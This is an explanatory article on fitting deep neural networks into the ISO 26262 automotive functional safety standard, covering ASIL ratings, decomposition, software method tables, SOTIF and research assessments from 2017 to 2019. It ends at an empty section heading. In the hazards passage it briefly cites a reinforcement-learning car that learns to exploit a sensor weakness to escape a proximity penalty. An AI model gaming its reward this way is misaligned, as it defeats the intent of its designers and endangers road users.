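# A common functional safety concept for deep learning in cars and its path into ISO 26262

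## What ISO 26262 requires and what a common concept for deep learning could mean

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding or a steering motor that turns without a command. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in November 2011 for passenger cars up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, from December 2018, also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, and a draft of the third is out for ballot in December 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but carmakers use the standard widely.

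Deep learning came into cars mainly through camera systems, where carmakers use deep neural networks (DNNs) to detect pedestrians, vehicles and lanes. A DNN is a many-layered model whose behaviour depends on parameters learned from data. ISO 26262, by contrast, grew out of engineering in which people specify what a component must do and then check the component against that specification. One way to reconcile the two would be a single safety concept for deep learning that competing companies would share and ISO could then add to the standard. This is harder than it sounds because ISO 26262 gives "safety concept" a specific definition.

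### The twelve parts

Part 1 of the standard defines the vocabulary, and Part 2 sets out the management duties. Parts 3 to 7 cover a product's life cycle, from the concept phase through system, hardware and software development to production, operation, service and decommissioning. Part 8 covers supporting processes such as change management, and Part 9 covers the safety analyses. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International describes Part 10 as guidelines, Part 11 as covering semiconductors and Part 12 as the adaptation for motorcycles. Parts 11 and 12 were new in 2018.

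The reference process in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is V-shaped. Engineers refine broad requirements into narrower ones down the left side, then test each level of the product against the requirements for that level up the right side. The process depends on requirements that are complete enough to test against.

### One braking system, from hazard to software

The work begins with defining the item, the vehicle-level system or combination of systems to which a company applies the standard. For a camera-based emergency braking system for pedestrians in an ordinary car, the item includes the camera, the software that detects pedestrians, the logic that decides to brake and the braking request the system sends, but not the brakes. The item definition also states what the system does and the assumptions made about it, such as the speeds at which it operates.

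Hazard analysis comes next. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) carried out this step and the ones after it for nine driver-assistance systems on a generic city bus. For emergency braking, they examined eight control actions, such as "increase brake torque", and found 60 ways that issuing or withholding one could be unsafe and 81 scenarios that might lead to them. Most of these fall under a few vehicle-level hazards, including the obvious two, braking too little and braking too much.

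A hazard has no rating until analysts put it in a situation. Failing to brake on an empty road harms nobody. So they combine each hazard with an operating situation and rate the resulting hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
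- Controllability, the chance that the driver or someone else can still avert the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

A matrix turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Leaving aside the zero classes, the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for quality management, and a company's ordinary quality processes suffice. Analysts must also describe situations broadly enough, because a description as narrow as a wet Tuesday evening on a left-hand bend with a cyclist ahead can make the exposure of almost any event look negligible, which would lower the ASIL.

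For the pedestrian system, illustrative ratings might look like this:

| | Missed braking | Unwanted braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | A pedestrian steps into a city street and the system does not brake | The system brakes hard on a fast road with nothing ahead and a car close behind |
| Severity | S3 | S2 |
| Exposure | E3 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C3 |
| Sum and ASIL | 9, ASIL C | 9, ASIL C |

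Becker and colleagues also arrived at ASIL C for both loss of braking and excessive braking by the bus system. But the ratings are judgements, and each step on any scale moves the result by a whole level. By the bus report's rule of thumb, C2 fits where 90 to 99 per cent of drivers could avert the harm, and C3 where fewer than 90 per cent could. An analyst could argue for C2 because the driver in the city street still has a working brake pedal, and that rating would lower missed braking to ASIL B. The published guidance for light vehicles, SAE's Recommended Practice J2980, gives a range of B to C for excessive braking and the full range from QM to D for insufficient braking, partly because it includes failures of the brakes themselves. Outsiders can't easily find out what manufacturers decided, since most keep their ASILs private for competitive and liability reasons.

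Each hazard then yields a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the highest ASIL of the hazards it addresses. Here the goals could be "prevent loss of braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" and "prevent braking when no collision is imminent", both at ASIL C. The functional safety concept comes after that. It is the set of requirements, assigned to parts of the item's architecture, that together achieve the safety goals. A shortened version for the example might have four requirements, all of which inherit ASIL C:

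| Element | Requirement | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Detect and report a frozen, blank or corrupted image | Both |
| Pedestrian detection | Report every pedestrian in the vehicle's path early enough to brake | Missed braking |
| Braking decision | Request hard braking only while a detection persists and the paths of car and pedestrian cross | Unwanted braking |
| System control and driver display | After a reported failure, switch off active braking and warn the driver in time | Both |

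A system reacts "in time" if it reaches a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest span between a fault and the hazardous event that could follow if no safety mechanism acted. For emergency braking, Becker and colleagues list switching off active braking and notifying the driver as one safe state. The system then no longer brakes, so this state counts as safe only because a driver who knows about the failure is still driving. An automated car without a driver would need a different safe state.

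The technical safety concept, which belongs to Part 4, refines the functional concept by assigning requirements to actual hardware and software. The camera requirement might become a counter and a checksum on every image. Under Part 6, developers then write software safety requirements, such as setting a failure flag when the counter does not change for three images in a row. The refinement works because each requirement is a more detailed version of the one above it.

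Pedestrian detection is hard to specify. A programmer told to "report every pedestrian" needs to know what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, and no one has written that down. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss the possibility that such functions are inherently unspecifiable, because people understand categories like "pedestrian" partly through examples and only partly through rules. Some rules do exist. For instance, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a height check can filter out some false detections. Developers use machine learning because such rules alone are not enough to build a detector.

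### How the ASIL determines the methods

Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles* has tables of methods for each stage of software development. For each ASIL, the tables mark a method as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or having no recommendation for or against it (o). The first three rows below come from the 2018 edition's table on modelling and coding guidelines. The last two come from the first edition's table on error handling, which Salay and colleagues reproduce.

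| Method or topic | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Style guides | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive implementation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |

Defensive implementation means, for example, checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing. This entry assumes a programmer who writes divisions, and several other entries make the same kind of assumption. Later assessments of neural networks examined these assumptions method by method.

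ISO 26262 lets a company replace even a "highly recommended" method with an unlisted one if it gives a rationale for why the replacement still meets the requirement behind the table. The company may also depart from a requirement if someone evaluates and accepts its reasons under the rules of Part 2. The 2018 edition therefore doesn't ban neural networks. Each company that wants to use one can write its own rationale, which may differ from other companies', and persuade its own assessor. A common concept would replace these private rationales with a shared public one.

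### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

Developing a complicated component to ASIL D is expensive and sometimes impracticable. Part 9 offers a way to lighten the load, ASIL decomposition, in which engineers turn one safety requirement into two redundant requirements and assign them to different elements, each of which may then carry a lower ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) permits these splits of an ASIL D requirement:

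- ASIL C(D) and ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) and ASIL B(D)
- ASIL D(D) and QM(D)

The letter in brackets records the ASIL of the original safety goal. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, every pair split from ASIL D adds up to 4. The splits of ASIL C, into B(C) and A(C) or into C(C) and QM(C), add up to 3. Engineers may split a requirement again, so that C(D) becomes B(D) and A(D).

When a safety requirement is split, each new requirement must satisfy the original one by itself, and the elements that implement the new requirements must be sufficiently independent. Without that independence, both elements keep the original ASIL.

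Suppose that two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both fail together once in ten thousand cases. If they always miss the same people, both fail once in a hundred, and the second detector adds cost but no safety. ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262 concerns systematic failures, the kind that design mistakes cause, so it does not use rates like these and leaves the numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged. The same reasoning still applies, however, and ISO therefore warns that duplicating a device or a piece of software is in general not enough to lower the ASIL, since both copies contain the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the same images come close to being such copies.

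When a safety mechanism monitors a function, the mechanism should receive the higher of the two ASILs because it is usually smaller and simpler. In principle, a deep learning network could therefore stay at QM while a conventional monitor is developed with the necessary rigour, but in the pedestrian example the monitor would have to meet the missed-braking requirement by itself, by detecting the pedestrian the network overlooked. This is much harder than checking an unwanted braking request.

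*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped draft the standard, reports that practitioners applied the decomposition rule in different ways, some of them inconsistent with its intent. The second edition keeps the clause on decomposition. The contents list of Part 9 in BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) shows a new annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applies the same independence condition to automated driving.

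### How a network learns to find pedestrians

In supervised learning, people first label the data. For a pedestrian detector they draw a box around every pedestrian in a large collection of images. The network starts with arbitrary numbers as its parameters, or weights, and produces useless boxes. A loss function ℓ measures how far each output lies from the label, and training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss small over all *N* labelled images:

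L(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(f(*xᵢ*; *w*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is an image, *yᵢ* its label and f(*xᵢ*; *w*) the network's output. The training program computes whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) note in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a DNN may contain hundreds of millions of weights. No engineer chose these weights, and a reviewer can learn little from reading them about how the network will respond to a particular pedestrian.

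The evidence has to come from testing the network on images it has not learned from. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator, using three separate data sets. They trained the model on development data and assessed it during development on internal test data. The final safety evidence rests on verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way. This separation matters because a network can score well by picking up accidental details of the images it trained on.

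Scoring a detector also involves choices. Testers usually count a pedestrian as found when the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes, divided by the total area they cover, is large enough. The detector gives each box a confidence value, and developers set the threshold above which a box counts. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often for shadows, so the choice of threshold trades off the example's two safety goals. In SMIRK, the formula for choosing among candidate models involved the same trade-off, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the whole project team must agree on that formula.

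Even if a detector finds all of 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below roughly one in a thousand, and only if the test images resemble what the car will meet. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set is always incomplete and may under-represent safety-critical cases, which are often rare. A test set drawn from the same source has the same problem. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining on the same data may produce a structurally different network, which makes it hard to apply an earlier safety assessment to a new version.

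### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults. Suppose a car fails to brake and hits someone. If radiation had flipped a bit in the memory that held a neural network's weights, the cause was a random hardware fault. If a programmer had swapped two colour channels before the image reached the network, it was a systematic software fault. But if every part worked as its developers built it, and the network did not recognise a person crouching beside a parked van at dusk, safety engineers call the cause a functional insufficiency. This is a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken.

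ISO 26262 leaves that last case out. The scope clause of Part 6 reads: "This document does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Becker and colleagues encountered the same exclusion with buses, where standing passengers fall over if an emergency braking system brakes too sharply. ISO 26262 covered ensuring that no failure made the bus brake harder than a chosen limit, but not choosing an acceptable deceleration for normal operation.

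A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In the process Borg and colleagues describe, developers look for conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that could trigger hazardous behaviour in a system that works as intended. They then change the function or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They use verification to address the hazardous scenarios they know about and validation to search for others, which they add to the known list. This work is done relative to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed the function.

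Faults and insufficiencies are harder to tell apart in a network than the example of the crouching pedestrian suggests. The network may have missed that person because the training images contained almost nobody crouching. Salay and colleagues treat defects in the training set, the learning algorithm and the network's topology as faults specific to machine learning, and conclude that the failure analysis of ISO 26262 still applies. Borg and colleagues place insufficiencies that originate in machine-learning components under SOTIF. Both descriptions can fit the same accident, but they lead to different work. Handling a fault involves the ASIL and its tables of methods, while handling an insufficiency involves searching for triggering conditions and judging the remaining risk. A company that uses a DNN for braking has to do both, and a common concept that stayed within ISO 26262 would leave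 out the most typical way a network fails.

### Three meanings of a common concept

The phrase "functional safety concept for deep learning" contains a mismatch. A functional safety concept belongs to one item and addresses the safety goals derived from that item's hazards, whereas deep learning is a way of implementing parts of many items. The concept phase is also supposed to be independent of implementation, so a functional safety concept, read strictly, would never mention a neural network. Becker and colleagues explain that the concept phase may name the function of a sensor without assuming a camera or a radar.

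In the bus analysis, the rating depends heavily on the item. A system that detects objects and pedestrians but only warns the driver received QM, while emergency braking, which also has to detect them, received ASIL C. Unintended acceleration was rated ASIL C for adaptive cruise control but ASIL A for automated parking, where speeds are low. A supplier could sell the same detection network for several of these systems, and the requirements on it would differ by system.

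"Common" could mean a reference concept for one class of function, since a single functional safety concept cannot cover all deep learning. For pedestrian emergency braking, for example, companies would agree on the hazards, safety goals, architecture and allocated requirements, and on the network's place among them. This meaning is the closest to what ISO 26262 calls a functional safety concept. There is some reason for optimism, because Becker and colleagues found that many safety measures for light vehicles would transfer to buses with little change. The ratings transfer less well, because a trained bus driver improves controllability and some buses cross a railway every day, which an average car rarely does. A reference concept would have to allow for such differences, and companies would have to discuss ASILs that they now keep to themselves. Each new class of function would also need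 its own reference concept.

Companies could instead agree on a shared set of requirements and methods for any DNN, whatever the item, similar to the tables in Part 6 for source code. Salay and colleagues proposed something of this kind when they recommended that ISO 26262 require specifications for training sets and measures of how well those sets cover the possible inputs. Part 11 of the 2018 edition is a precedent, since it covers semiconductors, which are also used in many different items. Suppliers also have an established way to develop a component before they know its item. They treat it as a "safety element out of context", assume the requirements it will have to meet, and leave the buyer to check those assumptions. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, devotes a chapter to this practice. Shared methods cannot determine how well a network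 must perform, however. A miss rate that is tolerable in a parking aid may be intolerable at 50 km/h, so the limit has to come from the item's own analysis.

A looser form of agreement is a shared template for the assurance argument, the structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. One such template is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York developed for machine learning in any autonomous system. It takes developers through six stages, from setting the scope to deploying the model, and supplies a reusable argument pattern and a list of 34 pieces of evidence to collect. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK in what they believe was the first comprehensive use by people other than its creators. This supports the template, although a single simulated system with a deliberately minimal operational design domain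 is an easy test. Even for this system, the safety case was large and the team had to work out the details itself. Another company could reuse the structure of the argument, but it would have to gather its own data, train its own network and decide how many missed pedestrians it can tolerate from its braking system.

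## The first assessments of ISO 26262 against neural networks, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in Canada, Sweden and Poland examined how well ISO 26262 fits machine learning. They largely agreed that a trained network cannot fully meet the standard's requirements for a complete specification and a review of its inner workings. They disagreed about whether to amend the standard, write a new one, or extend the documents that ISO 26262 already requires companies to produce.

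### Hazards, training sets and architecture

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo searched the ten parts of the first edition for places where the standard should treat a component trained by machine learning differently from a programmed one. They found five, all in the hazard analysis of Part 3 or the software development of Part 6. They presented the work to car engineers at a congress in Detroit in April 2018.

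One conflict concerns the definition of "hazard", which ISO 26262 ties to malfunctioning behaviour. Suppose a steering assistant works so well that its driver rarely steers. If the driver stops paying attention, this can count as foreseeable misuse under the standard and require countermeasures. But drivers who use the assistant exactly as intended may still lose skill over time and react badly when they have to intervene. Salay and colleagues wanted the definition to include such cases, which involve neither malfunction nor misuse. ISO addressed harm without a malfunction in a separate standard, SOTIF, whose first version appeared in January 2019.

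Salay and colleagues worried less about strange behaviour with an ordinary cause. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward. A car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. This behaviour comes from a badly designed reward, which the existing analysis can handle. They reasoned the same way about a defective training set because, like most software bugs, it causes wrong outputs for some inputs. They asked only that the standard require fault-finding tools made for machine learning, such as a method for tracing wrong classifications back to bad training data. Their argument does not address how often failures occur. Programmers can remove a bug once they know of it, whereas developers of a neural network expect some errors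 to remain.

The missing specification was harder to deal with. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard's requirements should depend on the function. The standard could require ordinary programming for functions that engineers can specify completely. For other functions, such as recognising pedestrians, it should require whatever rules do exist and a specification of the training set. Developers could list the people, postures and lighting conditions that the images must include, then check the images against that list. The researchers doubted that better data would be enough at high ASILs, because the number of possible inputs multiplies with each feature that can vary, so they wanted the standard to require fault tolerance too. For instance, a car might have two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treat a disagreement between them as a sign that one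 had missed somebody.

Salay and colleagues object more strongly to "end-to-end" driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes that assessors can divide a system into components, such as lane detection and path planning, and judge each one separately. An end-to-end network has no such components, and any internal structure that researchers find in it may change when developers retrain it. In some cases it also needs exponentially more training data. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage this design, and in their conclusion they go further and would allow machine learning only inside individual components. Tesla and others have since put end-to-end driving on public roads.

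### Scoring the software methods

The remaining conflict concerns the tables of methods in Part 6. Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods, of which 34 apply to software units, the smallest components that developers design and test separately. Because they had confined machine learning to individual components, they reported scores for these 34.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OK | Works as written | Analysis of boundary values, which tests inputs at the limits of the allowed range |
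| Adapt | Works after a change | Walk-through, in which colleagues read through the implementation together |
| N/A | Makes sense only for code | No multiple use of variable names |

About 40 per cent of the methods, or roughly 14 of the 34, fell into the last group, and the share was similar regardless of how strongly the standard recommended them. Most of the methods that carried over treat the component as a black box. An exception is fault injection, which developers can apply to a network by breaking connections or randomly changing weights. The highly recommended methods that carried over belonged mostly to the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least usable guidance where the risk is greatest.

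Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO describe methods by their purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose one that suits their technology. This would also help programmers who use less common types of programming language, since the tables are written for languages such as C.

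In Sweden, Henriksson, Borg and Englund took the scores to two functional safety experts for *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018). The researchers restricted the list to the 27 unit-level methods that are highly recommended at ASIL D, seven of which, according to the Canadian scores, needed adapting. The experts commented in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes.

| Method | Suggested adaptation |
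|---|---|
| Semi-formal notations | Use them to describe the training phase |
| Inspection | Inspect the training tools and the design of the network's architecture |
| Semi-formal verification | Apply it to the training phase |
| Back-to-back comparison test | Add requirements on test cases and sensitivity |
| Static code analysis | Current tools cover it |
| Branch coverage | Current tools cover it |
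| MC/DC, a stricter form of coverage | Current tools cover it |

The experts generally advised moving requirements from the finished network to how developers design and train it. They also wanted tests of how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and test cases that show when a network is uncertain or is operating outside the domain of its training data.

Henriksson and colleagues list branch coverage as covered in their table, although they call full branch coverage of a network irrelevant. Branch coverage measures how many of the alternative paths through a program the tests have exercised. A program that runs a neural network carries out nearly the same instructions for every image, so a single photograph may exercise almost all of them. Developers can then get excellent coverage results from existing tools without learning whether the network finds pedestrians. A count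 of applicable methods can therefore overstate how much assurance those methods provide. Two interviews are enough to raise such problems but not to settle them, and the paper's subtitle describes its results as initial.

### Part 6, requirement by requirement

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in Part 6, not only the methods. They counted 83 methods this time, apparently because they added the eight coding guidelines. They traced most of the difficulties to the lack of a complete specification and to people's inability to interpret how a network reaches its output.

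To measure each obstacle, they calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive it. For a given ASIL *a*, the score is

S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

where the sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(*m*) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't, and R(*m*, *a*) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. If only a recommended method survived out of a group that also had two highly recommended ones, the score would be 1/5, or 0.2. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

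| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people can't interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An opaque component has little effect on testing, because testers only need to know what the output should be. Verification loses three quarters of its weight, because much of it consists of people reading the design. A pedestrian network has both problems, and a method must remain usable under both, so the combined scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

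Some requirements still carry over unchanged. Under requirement 9.4.6, developers must test a software unit in an environment as close as possible to the one in which it will run. If they test it elsewhere, they must analyse the differences between the two environments and between the source code and the object code, and use that analysis to specify further tests in the target environment. Salay and Czarnecki consider this even more important for a neural network, which may learn accidental features of its training environment. The network could make errors just because the camera on the production car sits at a different angle from the one that collected the training images.

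Requirement 6.4.1 needs reinterpretation. It calls for software safety requirements for every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement assigned to software. The adapted version keeps this rule and adds that the software safety requirements must consist of the strongest partial specification of the behaviour that engineers can write and a specification of the training, validation and test data. The adapted version applies only to outputs that affect safety. For example, if the braking decision uses the box around an object but not its label, the labelling function doesn't need the same rigour.

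A partial specification is a rule that holds for every possible input, including scenes that nobody has photographed. It might state a necessary condition, such as the height limit for pedestrians, now eight feet instead of nine. It might state a sufficient condition, for example that an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair does not fit that description, so it can't serve as a definition. Another kind of rule is an invariant, a change to the image that must leave the answer the same:

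F(g(*I*)) = F(*I*) for every image *I*

Here F is the detector and g is the change to the picture, such as moving it one pixel to the right or adding snow. Developers can use these rules to generate training images, constrain training, check the finished network and monitor its output on the road.

The sufficient condition has a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. To apply it, a program must first recognise legs and torsos, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians. Invariants avoid this problem because software can add artificial snow to an image without recognising legs. But they establish only that the detector is consistent, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every invariant.

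Requirement 8.4.4, which lists ten design principles for source code, fails for neural networks. The principles include initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers, and avoiding recursion and unconditional jumps. They are meant to give the software eight properties, including correct data flow, simplicity, readability, robustness and testability. A trained network still needs these properties, but the principles do little to produce them because no programmer wrote its behaviour in variables and jumps. Salay and Czarnecki report that machine learning had no generally accepted principles to replace them. A rule that stated only the purpose, as the 2017 paper had recommended, would therefore have given developers a goal but no accepted way to reach it.

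Verdicts like this depend partly on how the assessor interprets a method. A back-to-back test, for example, compares a design model with the code that implements it. Salay and Czarnecki ruled it out for machine learning, although it was classed as adaptable in the 2017 scores. A developer could reasonably use it to compare the trained network with the version that runs in the car.

The report also proposes twelve new requirements. Three of them require developers to collect a data set, verify that it meets the data specification, and analyse and quantify its uncertainty, including sensor noise and gaps in their knowledge of how the training data differ from other data. Another requires developers to determine at the start of a project whether a safety requirement needs machine learning, and to use a programmed component if one would be acceptable. Under this rule, a company could train a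 network to "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" but not to "detect obstacles within 10 meters", because programmers can do the latter with radar or laser sensors and signal processing.

Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a company could sometimes replace the pedestrian requirement with the obstacle requirement and do without the network. In the emergency braking example, this would reduce missed braking but make the other safety goal harder to meet, because a car that brakes hard for every obstacle will also brake hard for an empty cardboard box, even when another car is close behind.

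Not all the new requirements suit deep learning. Under one of them, developers must show that each feature the model uses has a causal connection to its output. That is feasible when people have chosen the features, but a DNN learns its own from the images.

Testing raises a problem that rewording the standard can't fix. Under ISO 26262, unit tests must show that software meets its specification, so a failure on a known input is serious at every ASIL and developers must assess each one. A network with a one per cent error rate fails on 100 of 10,000 test images. Salay and Czarnecki point out that the rules are more lenient for hardware, where a very low failure rate is acceptable because nobody can eliminate random failures.

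### What the Swedish engineers reported

Swedish engineers in the research project SMILE asked whether the lenient rule could also apply to neural networks. In the project, the research institute RISE worked with the truck maker AB Volvo, the carmaker Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. Borg and colleagues reported the results in *Safely Entering the Deep*, which combines a literature review, six workshops with the industrial partners and a survey of practitioners.

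The workshops used the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. Participants wanted the detector to be robust, by which they usually meant "something you can trust", and to avoid both missed animals and false alarms in rain, dusk and sun glare. They did not know how far a truck maker could reuse images from a car, whose camera sits lower. This uncertainty affects any concept that companies want to share, because even two partners in the same project could not assume that their data were interchangeable. Discussion of ISO 26262 produced four open questions:

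- Is a DNN a single software unit or a larger component?
- Can misclassifications count as hardware failures, and do the standard's numerical targets for hardware then apply?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a DNN?
- Which measures of accuracy should requirements and tests use?

Treating misclassifications as hardware failures is attractive because it would replace a demand for no errors with a numerical target. But the target for ASIL D is very demanding. It allows less than one failure that violates the safety goal in 100 million hours of operation, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 images every hour. One misclassified image need not cause an accident, so the network could be wrong far more often than the target rate, but nobody had agreed how much more often. The comparison is also weak in principle, because a memory chip fails at unpredictable moments,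 whereas a fixed network, like a program with a bug, normally gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image.

For their literature review, Borg and colleagues started with 14 papers and followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 64, although four appear twice in the list. Twenty-nine of the 64 came from 2002 to 2007 and dealt mostly with neural networks in flight controllers, while 25 came from 2013 to 2016 and dealt mostly with cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from aerospace. They also found that none of the papers offered a solution to the problem of specifying requirements, which the Canadian researchers had concentrated on.

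In July and August 2017, 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems answered the survey. Borg and colleagues report that 38 of them worked mainly in Europe. Twenty worked on cars and 14 in aerospace. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Twenty-nine expected machine learning in safety-critical applications to become important to their organisation, and 29 said their organisation regarded checking it as particularly difficult. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. Respondents saw simulated test cases as the most promising approach, whereas the published papers more often proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or statistical methods.

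Borg and colleagues write in their abstract that the workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". The survey adds little support for this claim, because its rating questions did not ask about ISO 26262 and the researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups. The workshops are directly relevant, but they produced questions about how to apply the standard, which do not show that nobody can apply it. Borg and colleagues say they will discuss the main threats to validity, but they do not.

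The Swedish researchers cite Salay and colleagues for the claim that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing don't work for DNNs, and the two expert interviews began with the Canadian scores. Agreement between the Swedish and Canadian findings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analyses would have been.

The sample was small, but a larger survey would not change the fact that a line-by-line review won't work on a DNN's weights, which is clear from reading Part 6. The workshops showed that engineers at established vehicle makers had run into the problem and did not know how to solve it. This evidence can't show that manufacturers in Germany or Japan understood the problem in the same way or wanted the same solution, as a common concept would require.

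The word "largely" also overstates the conflict between ISO 26262 and machine learning. In their summary of the Part 6 review, Salay and Czarnecki found only the coding guidelines and design principles generally inapplicable, and most of ISO 26262 lies outside Part 6. Borg and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that "certain process requirements" conflict with machine learning, especially those on verification and validation.

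### Three proposals for closing the gap

All the proposals concerned requirements and methods for machine learning in general, not a reference concept for one function such as pedestrian braking.

Salay and Czarnecki wanted to amend Part 6, and their twelve new and three reworded requirements come close to a draft amendment. Companies could have kept their ASILs, V-shaped process and assessors. But much of the content was still being researched. If a standard requires developers to quantify the uncertainty in a data set and experts don't agree on how to do it, two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same work.

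Borg and colleagues thought that the gap probably called for new standards and did not believe in "quick fixes to patch ISO 26262". They argued that a safety standard records the best practice of its time, and that ISO 26262 was written long before DNNs in cars were an issue. This explains why the standard was out of date, but a new one would have had to record practice that was still unsettled. The Swedish researchers also kept open the option of adapting ISO 26262. The interview study, which Borg and Englund co-wrote, suggests ways to do this, and its workshop took place on 28 May 2018, the day the journal received the manuscript of *Safely Entering the Deep*. For their own next project they chose to develop a safety cage, a monitor that switches to conventional software when the network meets unfamiliar input. As they had expected, a new document did follow, when ISO published ISO/PAS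 8800, its specification for AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024.

In *Organization of ML-based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), who worked for the functional safety consultancy exida, rejected a separate standard as too slow. They argued that a sufficiently detailed standard would take a lot of work and time to write and review, and that the whole community of safety experts would have to agree on it. Their forecast was correct, since ISO/PAS 8800 appeared five years later and in a form that needs less consensus than a full International Standard.

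Their alternative was to fit machine learning into the existing work products, the documents and other results that ISO 26262 requires at each step. A network runs on hardware and exchanges data with software that must comply with the standard anyway. ISO 26262 also leaves many technical details open. It does not explain how to build a safe processor, for example, so in their view it did not have to explain how to build a safe network, and separate documents could provide that guidance. They illustrated the idea with a highway pilot that keeps a car in its lane:

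| Work product | Example of what it would contain |
|---|---|
| Item definition | The operational design domain: a dry highway in daylight, at up to 120 km/h |
| Hazard analysis | The pilot misplaces the road lines because their pattern is new to the model |
| Software safety requirements | Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10 per cent |
| Safety analyses report | Two similar DNNs trained on the same data may not be diverse enough, so developers should replace one |
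| Safety validation report | The driver can switch the pilot on in bad weather, outside its design domain |

Because the hazard in this example involves no broken part, the proposal also relies on ISO/PAS 21448, the first version of the SOTIF standard. Under the scheme, developers know where to record their decisions and assessors know where to look for them. *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) complements this work by surveying techniques from the machine learning literature and assigning them to phases of the V-shaped process.

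Under these work products, each company decides how good its network has to be. In the highway example, the functional safety requirement is that the vehicle recognise road lines "according to the defined evaluation criteria". If companies wanted common criteria, they would have to negotiate them in the separate guidance, which would bring back much of the delay that Radlak and colleagues hoped to avoid. In a later version of the paper, Radlak and colleagues describe their scheme as a preliminary proposal for use until a dedicated standard exists.

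## Placing a conventional safety monitor around a neural network, 2017 to 2026

The safety cage that the Swedish researchers chose for their next project uses the architecture that engineers most often propose as a common concept for deep learning. The network performs the difficult task and stays at QM. A simpler runtime monitor carries the ASIL, checks the network's inputs or outputs during driving, and triggers a safe reaction when it detects a problem. Competing companies could share this design without agreeing on how to train or test a network. ISO 26262 would barely need to change, since ASIL decomposition already lets a QM element work alongside a monitor that carries the full ASIL. However, the monitor must then meet the safety requirement without help from the network.

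### The SMILE plan

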